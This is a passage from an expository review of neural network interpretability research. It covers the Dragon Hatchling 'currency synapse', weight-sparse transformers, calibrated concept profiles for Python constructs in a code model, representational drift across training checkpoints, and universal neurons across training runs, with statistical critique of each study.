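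The name must then predict activations on texts that were not used to choose it. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, 79% of randomly chosen SAE features got a rule, but only 26% passed a test on held-out data. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used an easily copied test in which GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random neurons from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to classify 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron. The paper's specially designed sparse model scored 0.866, 43% better than an ordinary transformer with the same loss. The ordinary model therefore scored about 0.61, and guessing would give 0.5.

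This result does not refute Cammarata, since the ordinary transformer was a baseline in a controlled experiment and GPT-4o-mini is a weak explainer by 2026 standards. The experiment also sampled active examples in proportion to activation strength, so it gives little evidence about weak activations. A stronger test would divide each neuron's range into bands of activation strength, check the description in every band, and report how much the model's output depends on each one. A description that fails only where ablation has almost no effect would be good enough for most purposes. If it fails in a band that the model relies on, the auditor has missed one of the neuron's functions.

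No published audit of the 90% figure has all of these features. Inneratom-ai announced on 28 November that a labeling study to test the figure would come next.

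## The currency synapse in the Dragon Hatchling model

Some researchers try to build models whose parts are easier to read. In September 2025 the AI company Pathway published the Dragon Hatchling (BDH), a language model design in which connections between neurons change strength as the model reads. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański et al., 2025) reports that some individual connections, which it calls synapses, grow stronger when the text mentions a particular concept. Its main example is a synapse for currency.

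### A table that grows as the model reads

Like a transformer, BDH has weights that stay fixed after training, and it passes each token through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes two long lists, $x$ and $y$, each with one number per neuron. Both lists pass through ReLU, so none of the numbers is negative. Typically, only about 5% of the numbers in $y$ are above zero.

Each layer also has a table of connection strengths, $\sigma$, with a row and a column for every neuron. It starts at zero. When neuron $i$ is active in $y$ in one layer and neuron $j$ is then active in $x$ in the next, the model adds the product of the two activations to the entry for that pair. (The two activations belong to successive layers at the same token, not to successive words.) Older contributions fade. In the simplest version, the strength available when the model reaches token $t$ is

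$$\sigma_t(i,j) = \sum_{\tau<t} u^{\,t-\tau}\, y_\tau(i)\, x_\tau(j),$$

where $u$ is a number slightly below 1. Suppose $u$ is 0.9, and at the word "pound" neuron $i$ has an activation of 1.0 and neuron $j$ of 0.8. The entry stands at 0.72 for the next token, then 0.65, then 0.58. If "dollar" then adds a product of 0.5, the entry rises to 0.97. Kosowski and colleagues compare this to Hebbian learning, the idea in neuroscience that a connection strengthens when one neuron's activity leads to another's.

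To use the table, the model multiplies it by the current $x$. If neuron $j$ is active again, a strong entry brings back some of neuron $i$'s earlier activity. Multiplying out the sum shows that the result is

$$\sum_{\tau<t} u^{\,t-\tau}\, y_\tau\,(x_\tau\cdot x_t),$$

which is a sum of earlier $y$ lists, each weighted by how much its $x$ resembles the current one. This makes the table a form of attention. A transformer does the same job by storing a record of every earlier token and computing how relevant each one is to the current token. Its attention weights link positions in one text, so the weight between the fifth token and the twelfth has no meaning that carries over to another text. An entry in BDH's table always links the same two neurons, which is why a researcher can compare it across texts and try to name it.

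The table is harder to interpret because the trained models rotate the contributions as the text goes on, to keep track of position. This rotation can turn a positive contribution negative. Kosowski and colleagues discarded the negative entries before studying the table.

The trained models never store the table because it would take too much memory. They keep 256 numbers per neuron in each layer, each a weighted mixture of a whole column of the table. The researchers reconstructed the full table from the activations, but the reconstruction exactly matches the model's computation only in a version without normalization, a rescaling step that BDH models generally need to train. The currency synapse is therefore a number that the researchers calculated, and the model has access to it only as part of a mixture.

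### Finding the synapse

Kosowski and colleagues examined a model with 49,152 neurons, eight layers and four attention heads, which divide the neurons among them. By their formula, it has about 38 million parameters. They trained it on transcripts of the European Parliament in which English sentences alternated with their Spanish, Portuguese or French translations, for a total of 1.9 billion tokens. Each token was one byte, roughly a single letter.

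"The Dragon Hatchling" reconstructs the table for head 0 of layer 5, then searches it for entries whose values could separate sentences that contain a concept from sentences that don't. It presents two such entries, one for currencies and one for countries. In the printed examples, the currency entry's value rises sharply after currency names, including both "British Pound" and "livre sterling". This is some of the best evidence in the paper because the two phrases have no word in common and "livre sterling" names no country, so neither shared spelling nor a mention of Britain explains both responses.

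The jumps tend to be small while the model processes the translation of a sentence it has just read. A high value during the French half of an English–French pair may therefore be left over from the English half. The examples that start in French are better evidence that the entry responds to French.

The training task also makes a shared representation likely, because a model that translates between English and French benefits from treating "pound" and "livre" alike. That representation need not be in a single synapse, though, and the researchers do not report the results of their larger test by language.

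### The test on a hundred sentences

To check the currency entry, Kosowski and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 that discussed European politics without mentioning a currency. They recorded the entry's value for each sentence and applied the Mann–Whitney test, which compares each currency sentence with each politics sentence and counts how often the currency sentence has the higher value. This count, $U$, was 2,368 out of 2,500 pairs.

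Dividing $U$ by the number of pairs gives the AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{2368}{2500} = 0.947.$$

Kosowski and colleagues also report a rank-biserial correlation, which is the share of pairs that the currency sentence wins minus the share that it loses. This should be $2 \times 0.947 - 1 = 0.89$, but they print 0.86. The 0.86 is probably the error, because the reported p-value, below $10^{-14}$, agrees with the count. If the entry were unrelated to currency, $U$ would average 1,250 with a standard deviation of 145. A $U$ of 2,368 is 7.7 standard deviations above that average, which gives a p-value of about $6 \times 10^{-15}$ by the normal approximation. A correlation of 0.86 would mean a $U$ of 2,325 and a p-value of about $6 \times 10^{-14}$, which is above the reported bound. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, since either correlation shows a strong separation.

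The separation is still weaker than the name "currency synapse" suggests, because currency is rarer in ordinary text than in the test. If the entry's values are normally distributed with the same standard deviation for both kinds of sentence, an AUROC of 0.947 puts the means about 2.3 standard deviations apart. A threshold that catches 90% of currency sentences would then also catch about 16% of the others. If one sentence in a hundred mentions a currency, only about 5% of the sentences above that threshold would mention one.

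### One entry out of at least 151 million

In the published code, each of the four heads has 12,288 neurons, so the search covers about 151 million entries if both neurons of a pair must belong to head 0. A table for all the neurons in the layer would have 2.4 billion.

In a search over 151 million entries, some are sure to separate a few sentences of each kind perfectly by chance. With ten sentences of each kind, about 800 entries would do so, but with twenty the expected number drops to about 0.001. Kosowski and colleagues do not report how many sentences they used.

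Their test avoids most of this problem if, as their description suggests, ChatGPT wrote the hundred sentences after they had picked the entry, because luck in the search would not carry over to new sentences. Even if they had picked the best entry using the test sentences, noise would be an unlikely explanation. Multiplying the p-value by 151 million gives about one in a million, and multiplying it by 2.4 billion gives about one in 65,000. Picking the entry that way would make its AUROC too high, but some link with the currency sentences would remain.

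The size of the search matters much more for the general claim that BDH has monosemantic synapses. Kosowski and colleagues show two chosen entries, without saying how many concepts they looked for or how many searches failed. We can infer almost nothing about a typical entry from two successes among millions of candidates. To estimate how many entries are readable, researchers would need to sample them at random, as Cammarata did with 500 neurons of GPT-2 XL.

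A useful control would be to repeat the whole search on an untrained BDH model. Its neurons would respond to arbitrary strings of letters, and one of the millions of neuron pairs might respond to letters that are common in currency names, such as those in "dollar". That pair could pass a test on new English sentences without the model having learned anything about money, but it would be much less likely to also respond to "livre sterling".

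### What else could separate the sentences

The two sets of sentences probably differ in more than currency. The currency sentences are likely to contain more numbers and more words such as "inflation" and "exchange rate", so an entry that responds to financial news could produce the same result. The contrast set, which is about European politics, does rule out one simple explanation, that the entry responds to the letters "euro". Politics sentences presumably mention "European" often, so such an entry should not have separated the two sets so well.

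Better contrast sentences would change only the currency. "The committee discussed the euro" could be paired with "The committee discussed the treaty", and "a pound fell in value" with "a pound of butter". The hundred sentences show that the entry responds to something common in text about currency. They are a much weaker test of whether it also responds to other things, because the contrast sentences all share one subject.

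Because the table accumulates, an entry's value at the end of a sentence depends on everything before it, and longer sentences have more chances to raise it. If ChatGPT's currency sentences were longer, part of the separation might come from length. Strength left over from an earlier text would also affect the values. Kosowski and colleagues carried the table over from one passage to the next during training, and they do not say whether they reset it between test sentences. Both problems affect their printed examples less, because these show when the entry jumps as well as how high it gets. Measuring the increase at each token would extend this check to the hundred sentences.

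On the other hand, an entry that accumulates can show that the text mentioned currency recently, even when neither neuron is still active. For example, it might rise at "pound" and remain high ten words later. A researcher who wants to know what the model is keeping in memory might prefer such an entry to a neuron.

But the entry may contain no more information about currency than the two neurons do separately. Suppose neuron $j$ responds only to currency, while neuron $i$ is active on a random fifth of all tokens. Their entry would rise mainly on currency, and so would thousands of others in neuron $j$'s column, all because of neuron $j$. It would be more interesting if the pair were more selective than either neuron. If neuron $i$ responds to money and weights, and neuron $j$ to money and countries, only money activates both. Recording a running total of each neuron's activity alone, on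 the same hundred sentences, would distinguish these cases. Kosowski and colleagues report no such comparison.

### Whether the model uses it

Kosowski and colleagues do not report removing the currency entry to see what changes, so their results do not show that the model uses it. The formula gives some reason to expect an effect, since a strong entry feeds into the model's computation whenever neuron $j$ is active again. But the model stores neuron $j$'s whole column, which covers at least 12,288 pairs, in only 256 numbers, so at most 256 of the column's entries can vary independently. Other entries could outweigh or duplicate the currency entry's effect.

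A researcher can still ablate the entry by calculating how much it contributes to each of the 256 numbers, subtracting that amount, and letting the model continue. If the entry matters for currency, the model should become worse at predicting the end of "British Pound" after reading "livre sterling", and its predictions for sentences about the weather should barely change. As a control, the researcher could remove an arbitrary entry of the same strength.

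### Follow-up work on BDH in 2026

Pathway's main follow-up, *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026), tests what BDH can do rather than what its synapses mean. It describes a version with 150 million parameters that solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, each of which shows a few pairs of colored grids and requires the solver to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. With two attempts at each puzzle, the model solved 29.5% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, for about $0.0007 per puzzle.

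In one experiment relevant to the table, each task gave the model examples of a new set of two to eight color substitutions and asked it to apply them to new sequences. It got all 96 answers right. A memory for associations should allow this, although a transformer can also learn a mapping from examples in its prompt. In another experiment, the model had to swap two colors within a small pattern, and it succeeded in only 26 of 72 cases. It is hard to guess from such scores what the memory contains.

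Engdahl and colleagues report no readings of individual synapses. They also keep the exact update rules proprietary, and the outside researchers who reproduced the 29.5% result had no access to the weights. Anyone who wants to look for a currency synapse would have to use the 2025 design, whose code is public. CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026) describes an independent run of that design with 25.3 million parameters, which was meant only to check that the model could be trained and generate text.

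On the Hugging Face page for *The Dragon Hatchling*, the team said it planned to release notebooks of the synapse experiments, which would make the search easier to repeat. Pathway's *What emerges in trained BDH models* still presents the currency synapse as evidence that individual synapses encode concepts, not tokens. The contrast with tokens is a weak test for this model, because each token is a single byte and no byte means "currency".

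### Transformers with very few connections

OpenAI researchers made a transformer easier to read by removing most of its connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons, so this training pushes the model toward simpler parts.

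Few of BDH's neurons are active at once, but its weight matrices are full, and no part of its training was designed to make synapses readable. Gao and colleagues instead limited the number of connections and only mildly limited activity, allowing about one activation in four to be nonzero.

They tested their models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did it well when every other part of the model was frozen at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well.

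The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron is positive after any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. When Gao and colleagues removed only a circuit's parts from the network, performance on its task fell sharply. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary for these tasks, a much stronger result than the test of the currency synapse produced.

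The researchers also used one circuit to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. In a long list this average should shrink, and the model should start to treat the list as if it were not nested. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. Predicting a failure nobody had looked for is stronger evidence for the explanation than fitting the examples used to find it.

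Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They were also difficult to scale past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable. BDH does not have these drawbacks. On a translation task, a variant with additional gating matched a GPT-2-style transformer at every size from 25 million to 800 million parameters. In exchange, BDH's design gives a much less direct guarantee than sparse models do that any particular connection is simple.

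Sparsity didn't make every part of the circuits readable. Some parts still responded to several things, especially in harder tasks, and some carried information in how active they were, not just in whether they were active. Gao and colleagues examined three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They also began training sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. By changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translating that change into the ordinary model, they made the ordinary model much more likely to close a string with the wrong mark. They describe this work as preliminary.

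### Naming single weights by removing them

Naming a single weight in these sparse models is the closest counterpart to naming a synapse. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They ablated one weight by setting it to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules describing those places. One rule might be that the token is a number in the 200s.

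They then tested each rule by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_{\varnothing}$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where rule $f$ applies, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\varnothing} - L_0}.$$

They repeated the calculation with the weight restored only where the rule did not apply, and called the result the inverse. For example, suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves 0.0001 of that rise, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is the lower of recovery and one minus the inverse, which is 0.8 here. A weight passed if it scored at least 0.75 and its rule covered no more than half the text.

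| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on new text | Passed reliably over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model trained on general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

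These percentages cover only nonzero weights drawn at random from the MLP layers. The sparse story model did better than the ordinary model with the same architecture, so the difference is probably due to sparsity. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model had no rule that worked reliably.

The drop across the table also shows how easily a large search can mislead. In Pythia-70m, the best of 100 rules seemed to explain 12% of weights when tested on the text used to write the rules, but only 0.4% of weights passed the strictest check. Roughly a quarter of the weights that most affected the sparse models' predictions passed it.

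## Python constructs in a code model, read as a measurement

The hundred sentences used to test the currency synapse probably differed in more than currency, and one set of sentences can't show how much the result would change with another. Wilam's calibrated concept profiles, from November 2026, address both problems. A program writes the prompts and varies everything around the concept at known rates. It then writes a second set the same way, and the difference between the two readings serves as a unit of noise.

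Wilam applied the method to OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model with 24 layers of 6,144 gated neurons, or 147,456 in all. The concepts are Python constructs, meaning pieces of grammar, such as the for loop, and built-in names, such as "len". Code suits this kind of study because a parser can decide whether a word is playing its grammatical role, whereas a person has to judge whether "Dollar General" counts as currency. Other work has looked at whole programming languages. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) identified language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1 for most languages, but not for Java or C#.

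### Three sets of prompts

To read the for loop construct from the model, the program generates three sets of short Python prompts. Set A contains real loops, such as `for x in range(n):`. Set B contains the word "for" elsewhere, in a string, a comment, a variable name or a comprehension, which is Python's one-line way of building a list. Set C contains ordinary code that wasn't written to feature any particular construct.

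Sets A and B have 720 prompts each. The program draws eight loop shapes, including one that counts over a range and one that exits early, from 1,280 possible ones. It then places each shape in 90 surroundings, which vary in the subject of the variable names (finance, biology and so on), whether the loop sits inside a function, and how much unrelated code comes first. Names, numbers and neighbouring statements appear about as often as they do in 253,398 public Python files.

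Wilam used public files because, by Wilam's account, OpenCoder's developers had not released their training data. But the developers' paper, *OpenCoder* (2024), lists a reproducible pretraining dataset among the released materials, so a later study might be able to match the model's training data more closely.

The design improves on *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026), which studied 106 Python constructs in a small sparse transformer six months earlier. That study counted a neuron as active if its activation passed a fixed threshold. On average, 1.6% to 9.9% of a grammar construct's neurons responded to its role and not merely to its keyword, depending on two threshold settings. This share was larger for grammar constructs than for built-in names at every setting, but the study did not measure how much the shares would vary with other prompts, and it included no ablation.

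### One number per neuron

Wilam records each neuron's activation at the construct's first token, which is "for" in a loop. Averaging over set A evens out the details of individual prompts. Subtracting the average over set B removes the activation that the word "for" produces on its own.

The difference is still on each neuron's own scale. Set C provides a common one. Let $a_j$ be neuron $j$'s activation, and let $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ be its mean and standard deviation on ordinary code at the same kind of position. Then

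$$z_j = \frac{a_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad p_j = \text{mean of } z_j \text{ over set A} \;-\; \text{mean of } z_j \text{ over set B}.$$

The profile is the list of all 147,456 values of $p_j$. Suppose one neuron averages 0.9 on loops and 0.4 on set B, with an ordinary spread of 0.25, and another averages 8.5 and 8.0, with a spread of 10. Both differences are 0.5, but dividing by the spread gives profile entries of 2 for the first neuron and 0.05 for the second.

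A "kind of position" combines a token's class, such as keyword or identifier, with the fifth of the prompt it appears in, which makes 20 kinds. Without this grouping, a neuron that is always active near the start of a text could look selective for any construct that tends to come early. The choice of grouping affects which neurons get named. When Wilam used coarser groupings, the median overlap with the originally named neurons was 73% to 87%, usually lower than the overlap between two draws of prompts.

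Wilam calls the 5% of neurons with the largest entries for a construct its carriers, so every construct has exactly 7,373. Since 169 constructs have carriers, the average neuron belongs to more than eight carrier sets. Being a carrier of the for loop is therefore a much weaker property than being a "for-loop neuron", and Wilam does not claim that neurons are concepts.

Wilam wrote prompts for 188 constructs and dropped 19 because the reading position did not fall on a consistent token. One cause is that the tokenizer often merges a symbol with its neighbours. The dropped constructs include function calls, function definitions and plain assignment, which are some of the most common in Python code.

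### The second draw and the tests that must pass

The program then writes sets A and B again, using the same eight shapes with new names and surroundings. Wilam compares the two resulting profiles by their cosine, which is 1 when they have the same pattern. The median over the constructs was 0.986. The noise unit is the corresponding distance,

$$d = \sqrt{2\,(1-\cos)},$$

which is 0.17 for a cosine of 0.986. Any other difference, such as that between two constructs or two stages of training, can then be stated as a multiple of $d$.

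The two draws' sets of carriers also overlap by about 84% in the trained model, against 5% for two random sets. In a version of OpenCoder with random weights the overlap is 28%, so the prompts and the architecture alone produce some overlap.

Wilam interprets a profile only after it passes two null tests. One shuffles which prompts belong to set A and which to set B, and the other compares two halves of the same set. Both should produce only sampling noise. In the 31 constructs with the necessary data, the real profile was a median of 10.7 times as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled results and 12.8 times that of the split halves. It was never less than about six times as large. Chance differences between prompts therefore can't explain the profiles. But a systematic difference between the sets would pass both tests, even if it had nothing to do with the loop's grammatical role.

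Wilam meant each neighbouring statement to appear in the two sets at rates within 15 percentage points of each other. For eight compound statements, including "for", the largest gap was between 19 and 68 points. Correcting the mismatch moved the profile of "for" by 2.95 noise units and that of "with", the statement Python uses to manage resources such as open files, by 5.50. The carriers of "for" stayed about the same, but the original and corrected sets of carriers for "with" overlapped by only 77%.

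Profiles also depend on the mix of surrounding code. When Wilam re-weighted the prompts to other proportions, the profile moved by a median of 2.34 noise units, and by less than one unit for only four of the 188 constructs. This resembles what happened to neuron 221 in BERT but is much milder, since the median cosine between the original and re-weighted profiles was still 0.91. Even so, a profile describes a construct in a stated mix of code. The 2.34 may be somewhat inflated, because both draws share the same eight shapes and a noise unit that included the choice of shapes would be larger.

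Wilam lists further restrictions. Adding code before the construct changes the reading of eight statements. For the `for` statement, it affects 49% of the neurons, or 31% when the kind of position is held fixed. The stated intervals are too narrow for 33 constructs. The prompts have a median length of only 55 tokens, and nobody has repeated the study on a second model. The method also reads only constructs named in advance, so it can't discover an unexpected one, whereas a sparse autoencoder might.

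Storage is a practical obstacle. Saving average activations for every neuron, construct, prompt shape and kind of position takes 27.6 GB per checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at some point in training). Wilam recorded 61 checkpoints and kept data for individual prompts at four of them, which took about 2 TB in total. Wilam published the prompts, code and carrier sets, but only a small sample of the full record.

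### How much two uses of "for" share

The noise unit provides a scale for judging whether the model treats the word "for" as one thing. OpenCoder's tokenizer uses one token for "for" when the loop is indented inside a function and another when it is at the top level of a file. The table shows how much the carrier sets overlap.

| Comparison | Overlap of carriers |
|---|---|
| Two random sets | 5% |
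| "For" in a loop and "for" in a comprehension | 25% to 27% |
| Indented loop and top-level loop | 49% |
| The same loop, from two draws of prompts | 87% |

The neurons that carry a construct depend partly on the word and partly on its role. Two uses of the same word share about a quarter of their neurons, five times what chance would give, and two tokens with the same role share about half. Similarly, the neurons for "if" as a statement and "if" inside an expression overlap by 27%.

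The quarter probably understates how many neurons respond to both uses. Set B subtracts the response to the word itself, but for words with several roles, about a fifth of its prompts on average use the word in another role. A neuron that responds equally to loops, comprehensions and comments would be active in every case and appear in neither carrier set.

### The cost of removing the carriers

Sixteen constructs contain a point where the grammar determines or strongly limits what comes next. After `for x in y`, for example, Python requires a colon. Wilam set a construct's carriers to zero, measured how much the model's loss rose at these points, and subtracted the average rise caused by zeroing random sets of the same size. The table gives the median over the 16 constructs at three stages of training.

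| Training so far | Extra loss from removing the carriers | 95% interval | Constructs with a positive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion tokens | 0.06 nats | 0.02 to 0.14 | 12 of 16 |
| 83.9 billion tokens | 0.25 nats | 0.03 to 0.66 | 14 of 16 |
| 2.03 trillion tokens | 0.40 nats | 0.10 to 0.70 | 14 of 16 |

A rise of 0.40 nats cuts the probability the model assigns to the correct token by about a third. The effects varied widely around the median. Removing the carriers of "try", which begins Python's error-handling statement, raised the loss by 5.95 nats more than removing a random set. Only eight of the 16 constructs individually had a larger effect at the end than any of 320 random sets.

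This shows that the carriers matter as a group, which recording alone could not show, but not that they matter specifically to their own construct. Carriers are concentrated among neurons that belong to many sets, so removing them may damage the model's handling of Python in general. Removing the carriers of "while" and measuring the loss on "for" would be a stricter control than removing a random set of neurons.

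### Why a probe's accuracy stops being useful

Wilam also trained linear probes to tell set A from set B using one layer's activations, and tested them on structural shapes the probes had not seen. Median accuracy on the residual stream was 65% with random weights and 99.8% at the first saved checkpoint, after 0.2% of training. By the end it was 99.9%, with at least 145 of the 164 constructs at 99% or higher. Accuracy therefore can't be used to rank the constructs or to measure what changed during the rest of training. AUROC saturated too, as did scores on the harder task of telling a loop from a comprehension.

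A probe also produces a margin, the distance of a prompt from the boundary between the two classes. The median margin did keep changing, from 13.8 at 4.19 billion tokens to 16.5 at 83.9 billion and 14.8 at the end. But the margin is one number per construct and can't be used to identify individual neurons.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to probes, because the ones used here read a whole layer. A sparse probe restricted to a handful of neurons would identify those neurons, and its accuracy would probably be low enough to separate easy constructs from hard ones. The profile is also closely related to a probe, since adjusting it for the correlations among neurons gives the direction that one simple kind of probe uses. Some of the profile's numbers also saturate, such as the agreement between the two draws, which was between 0.981 and 0.989 at every trained checkpoint.

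High accuracy doesn't show that a probe has found the intended concept either. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this on an image classifier with 148 concepts, such as "horse". For each concept, they trained a probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without, then collected images that the probe wrongly classified as containing the concept. They trained a second probe with these mistakes in place of the real examples. On new images, the second probe averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for guessing. Most of the ordinary probe's success could therefore have come from things that tend to accompany the concept. Wilam's set B guards against this problem only as far as its surroundings match those of set A.

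### Carriers that keep changing during training

All the readings so far describe a model at one point in training. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed the carriers of the 169 constructs through 35 checkpoints, from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens. Before reading the data, Wilam predicted that the carriers of most constructs would eventually settle, but no construct's carriers did.

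At positions where grammar constrains the next token, the model's loss reached its floor within the first 4% of training, by 84 billion tokens, and stayed flat afterwards in 20 of 24 cases. Over the same period, the model came to depend more on whichever neurons were carriers at the time, as the ablation results show, but the carriers themselves kept changing. Late in training, about 46% of them changed between checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, or about 5% of the run. Redrawing the prompts at a single checkpoint accounts for 16 of those 46 points, which leaves a real change of about 30 points, down from 40 early in training.

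Only 14% of the neurons that carried a construct at 84 billion tokens were still in that construct's set at the end of training. Removing these early carriers from the finished model raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons, with an interval that includes zero. So the early carriers had mostly lost that function, even though the model handled the construct as well as before.

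The 5% cutoff does not explain the result. Wilam tried six cutoffs, with sets as small as 744 neurons, and the sets never settled for any construct. The rule for detecting a settling date deserves more scrutiny, because Wilam changed it after seeing the data. The original rule dated the settling of twelve constructs to the same late checkpoint, because the last checkpoints have only close neighbours for comparison, and these differ less. Wilam tested the corrected rule by inserting artificial settling into the data. It detected abrupt settling in at least 99% of cases, and gradual settling equally well if it happened before about 500 billion tokens. It never detected gradual settling at 1 trillion tokens or later, so the sets may still have settled gradually near the end of training.

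Neuroscientists see a similar pattern in animals, called "representational drift", in which behaviour can stay stable while the neurons associated with it change over days and weeks. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows mathematically how this can happen in deep linear networks, a simplified kind of neural network. Many settings of the weights compute exactly the same function, so the weights can move among these settings and change the hidden activations without changing the output. A decoder trained on the initial activations soon stops working.

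Wilam thinks this kind of account fits OpenCoder best. Neurons that left a construct's set came back 57% of the time, compared with 17% for similar neurons outside the set, though the full set never reassembled. This suggests that a lasting pool of neurons can carry the construct, and that the selection in use changes. In the one layer Wilam measured, the weights also moved less than a free random walk would, and the gap grew, as if they were confined to a shrinking region.

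The data did not support Cammarata's idea that neurons branch out from one meaning to related ones. If they did, a neuron leaving one construct's set should begin responding to related constructs more than to others. An early analysis seemed to show this for constructs that share a token, but the effect disappeared once Wilam accounted for the composition of the prompts. This is weak evidence against the idea, because Cammarata's evidence concerned image models and Wilam's test covers only departures from broad carrier sets. The carriers of the indented and top-level forms of a keyword did grow more alike for all twelve constructs that have both, which suggests a gradual move from the token towards the role.

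### Studies that found more stability

Other studies chose which neurons to follow through training in different ways and reached different answers. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranked neurons by how much they raised the probability of the right answer on 906 examples of 12 simple relations, such as a country and its capital. In OLMo-7B, an ordinary transformer, the top 1% changed almost completely between checkpoints. The top neurons were far more stable in a mixture-of-experts model from the same laboratory, though its training data also differed. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracked the neurons with the largest effect on subject-verb agreement in Pythia models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed neurons that have a close match in other training runs.

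| Study | Neurons followed | How many persisted |
|---|---|---|
| Wilam | The 5% most selective for a Python construct | 14% between 84 billion tokens and the end |
| Wang and colleagues, ordinary model | The 1% with the most effect on the relations | Overlap of at most 10.2% between neighbouring checkpoints |
| Wang and colleagues, mixture of experts | The same | Overlap of up to 44.2% between neighbouring checkpoints |
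| Yao and colleagues | The smallest group with half the effect on agreement | Median of 85% present at every checkpoint after step 8,000 |
| Nandan and colleagues | Neurons matched in another run | Over 80% still matched at a later checkpoint |

The percentages use different scales. Wang and colleagues divide the number of neurons common to both sets by the number in either, so their 10.2% means that about 18.5% of one set appears in the other. The gap between the studies is still large. Choosing neurons by their effect on the output can't fully explain it, because Wang and colleagues did that and still found rapid turnover.

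The size of the group may matter more. In the larger Pythia model, Yao and colleagues needed only 21 neurons at step 18,000, and 18 of them were still in the group at the end. A small core of very influential neurons could persist while thousands of weaker ones come and go. Following both kinds of group in one model, with a noise unit for each, would test this. Until then, a list of neurons made at one checkpoint should be treated as describing only that checkpoint, and rechecked if the model is trained further.

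### Few neurons recur across training runs

Another way to test whether neurons are natural units is to train the same model from several different random starting weights and look for the same neurons in each copy. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) did this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* with five copies of GPT-2 at each of two sizes. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens and computed the correlation between every neuron in one copy and every neuron in the others.

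With so many candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by chance. As a baseline, the researchers also searched for the best match among random mixtures of each layer's neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is its highest correlation with a real neuron minus its highest correlation with a mixture, averaged over the other four copies. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess exceeded 0.5, and acknowledged that no principled threshold exists.

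In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. These neurons were unusually easy to interpret. They were mostly inactive with occasional strong activations, as one would expect from neurons that detect a single thing. Many responded to one word or part of a word, and 18 letters of the alphabet had neurons of their own. Others responded to a comma in the previous token, to the position in the text, or to places in Canada or Japan.

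Gurnee and colleagues took the low percentage as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a network's behaviour. The percentage only partly supports that conclusion, because a neuron can have a clear meaning in one run and no counterpart in another if the two runs divide the same subject differently. For instance, one run might have a neuron for Canada where the other has separate neurons for Canadian cities and for ice hockey. The result is stronger evidence against the idea that researchers could name neurons once and reuse the names in every similar model.

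Universal neurons are few but seem to matter disproportionately. In the later GPT-2 Small study, Nandan and colleagues found that the share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.71% between 100,000 and 300,000 training steps. They also found that removing these neurons changed the model's predictions far more than removing other neurons did, with those in the first layer having by far the largest effect.

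It is unclear whether larger models have proportionally fewer universal neurons. The drop from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium suggests they do, but *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the drop could come from the baseline. If the best match among the random mixtures improves with size faster than the best match among real neurons, the excess over the baseline shrinks even when the real matches are as good as before. A baseline held constant across sizes would separate the two explanations. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) instead counts the neurons that different models share and fits the count with a power law, $c\,x^{\alpha}$, where $x$ is model size. With size measured in neurons, any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 would mean that larger models have more shared neurons but a smaller proportion of them.

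## Neurons selected for a language, for hallucination and for personality

Wilam ranked neurons for each Python construct by a difference of means. Researchers who study broader traits, such as the language of a text or whether an answer is false, have mostly used two other methods. They either compare how often a neuron fires in different conditions or train a classifier that may use only a few neurons. Both methods produce short lists of neurons that predict the trait well, but changing those neurons often affects the model's behavior much less than their predictive accuracy would suggest.

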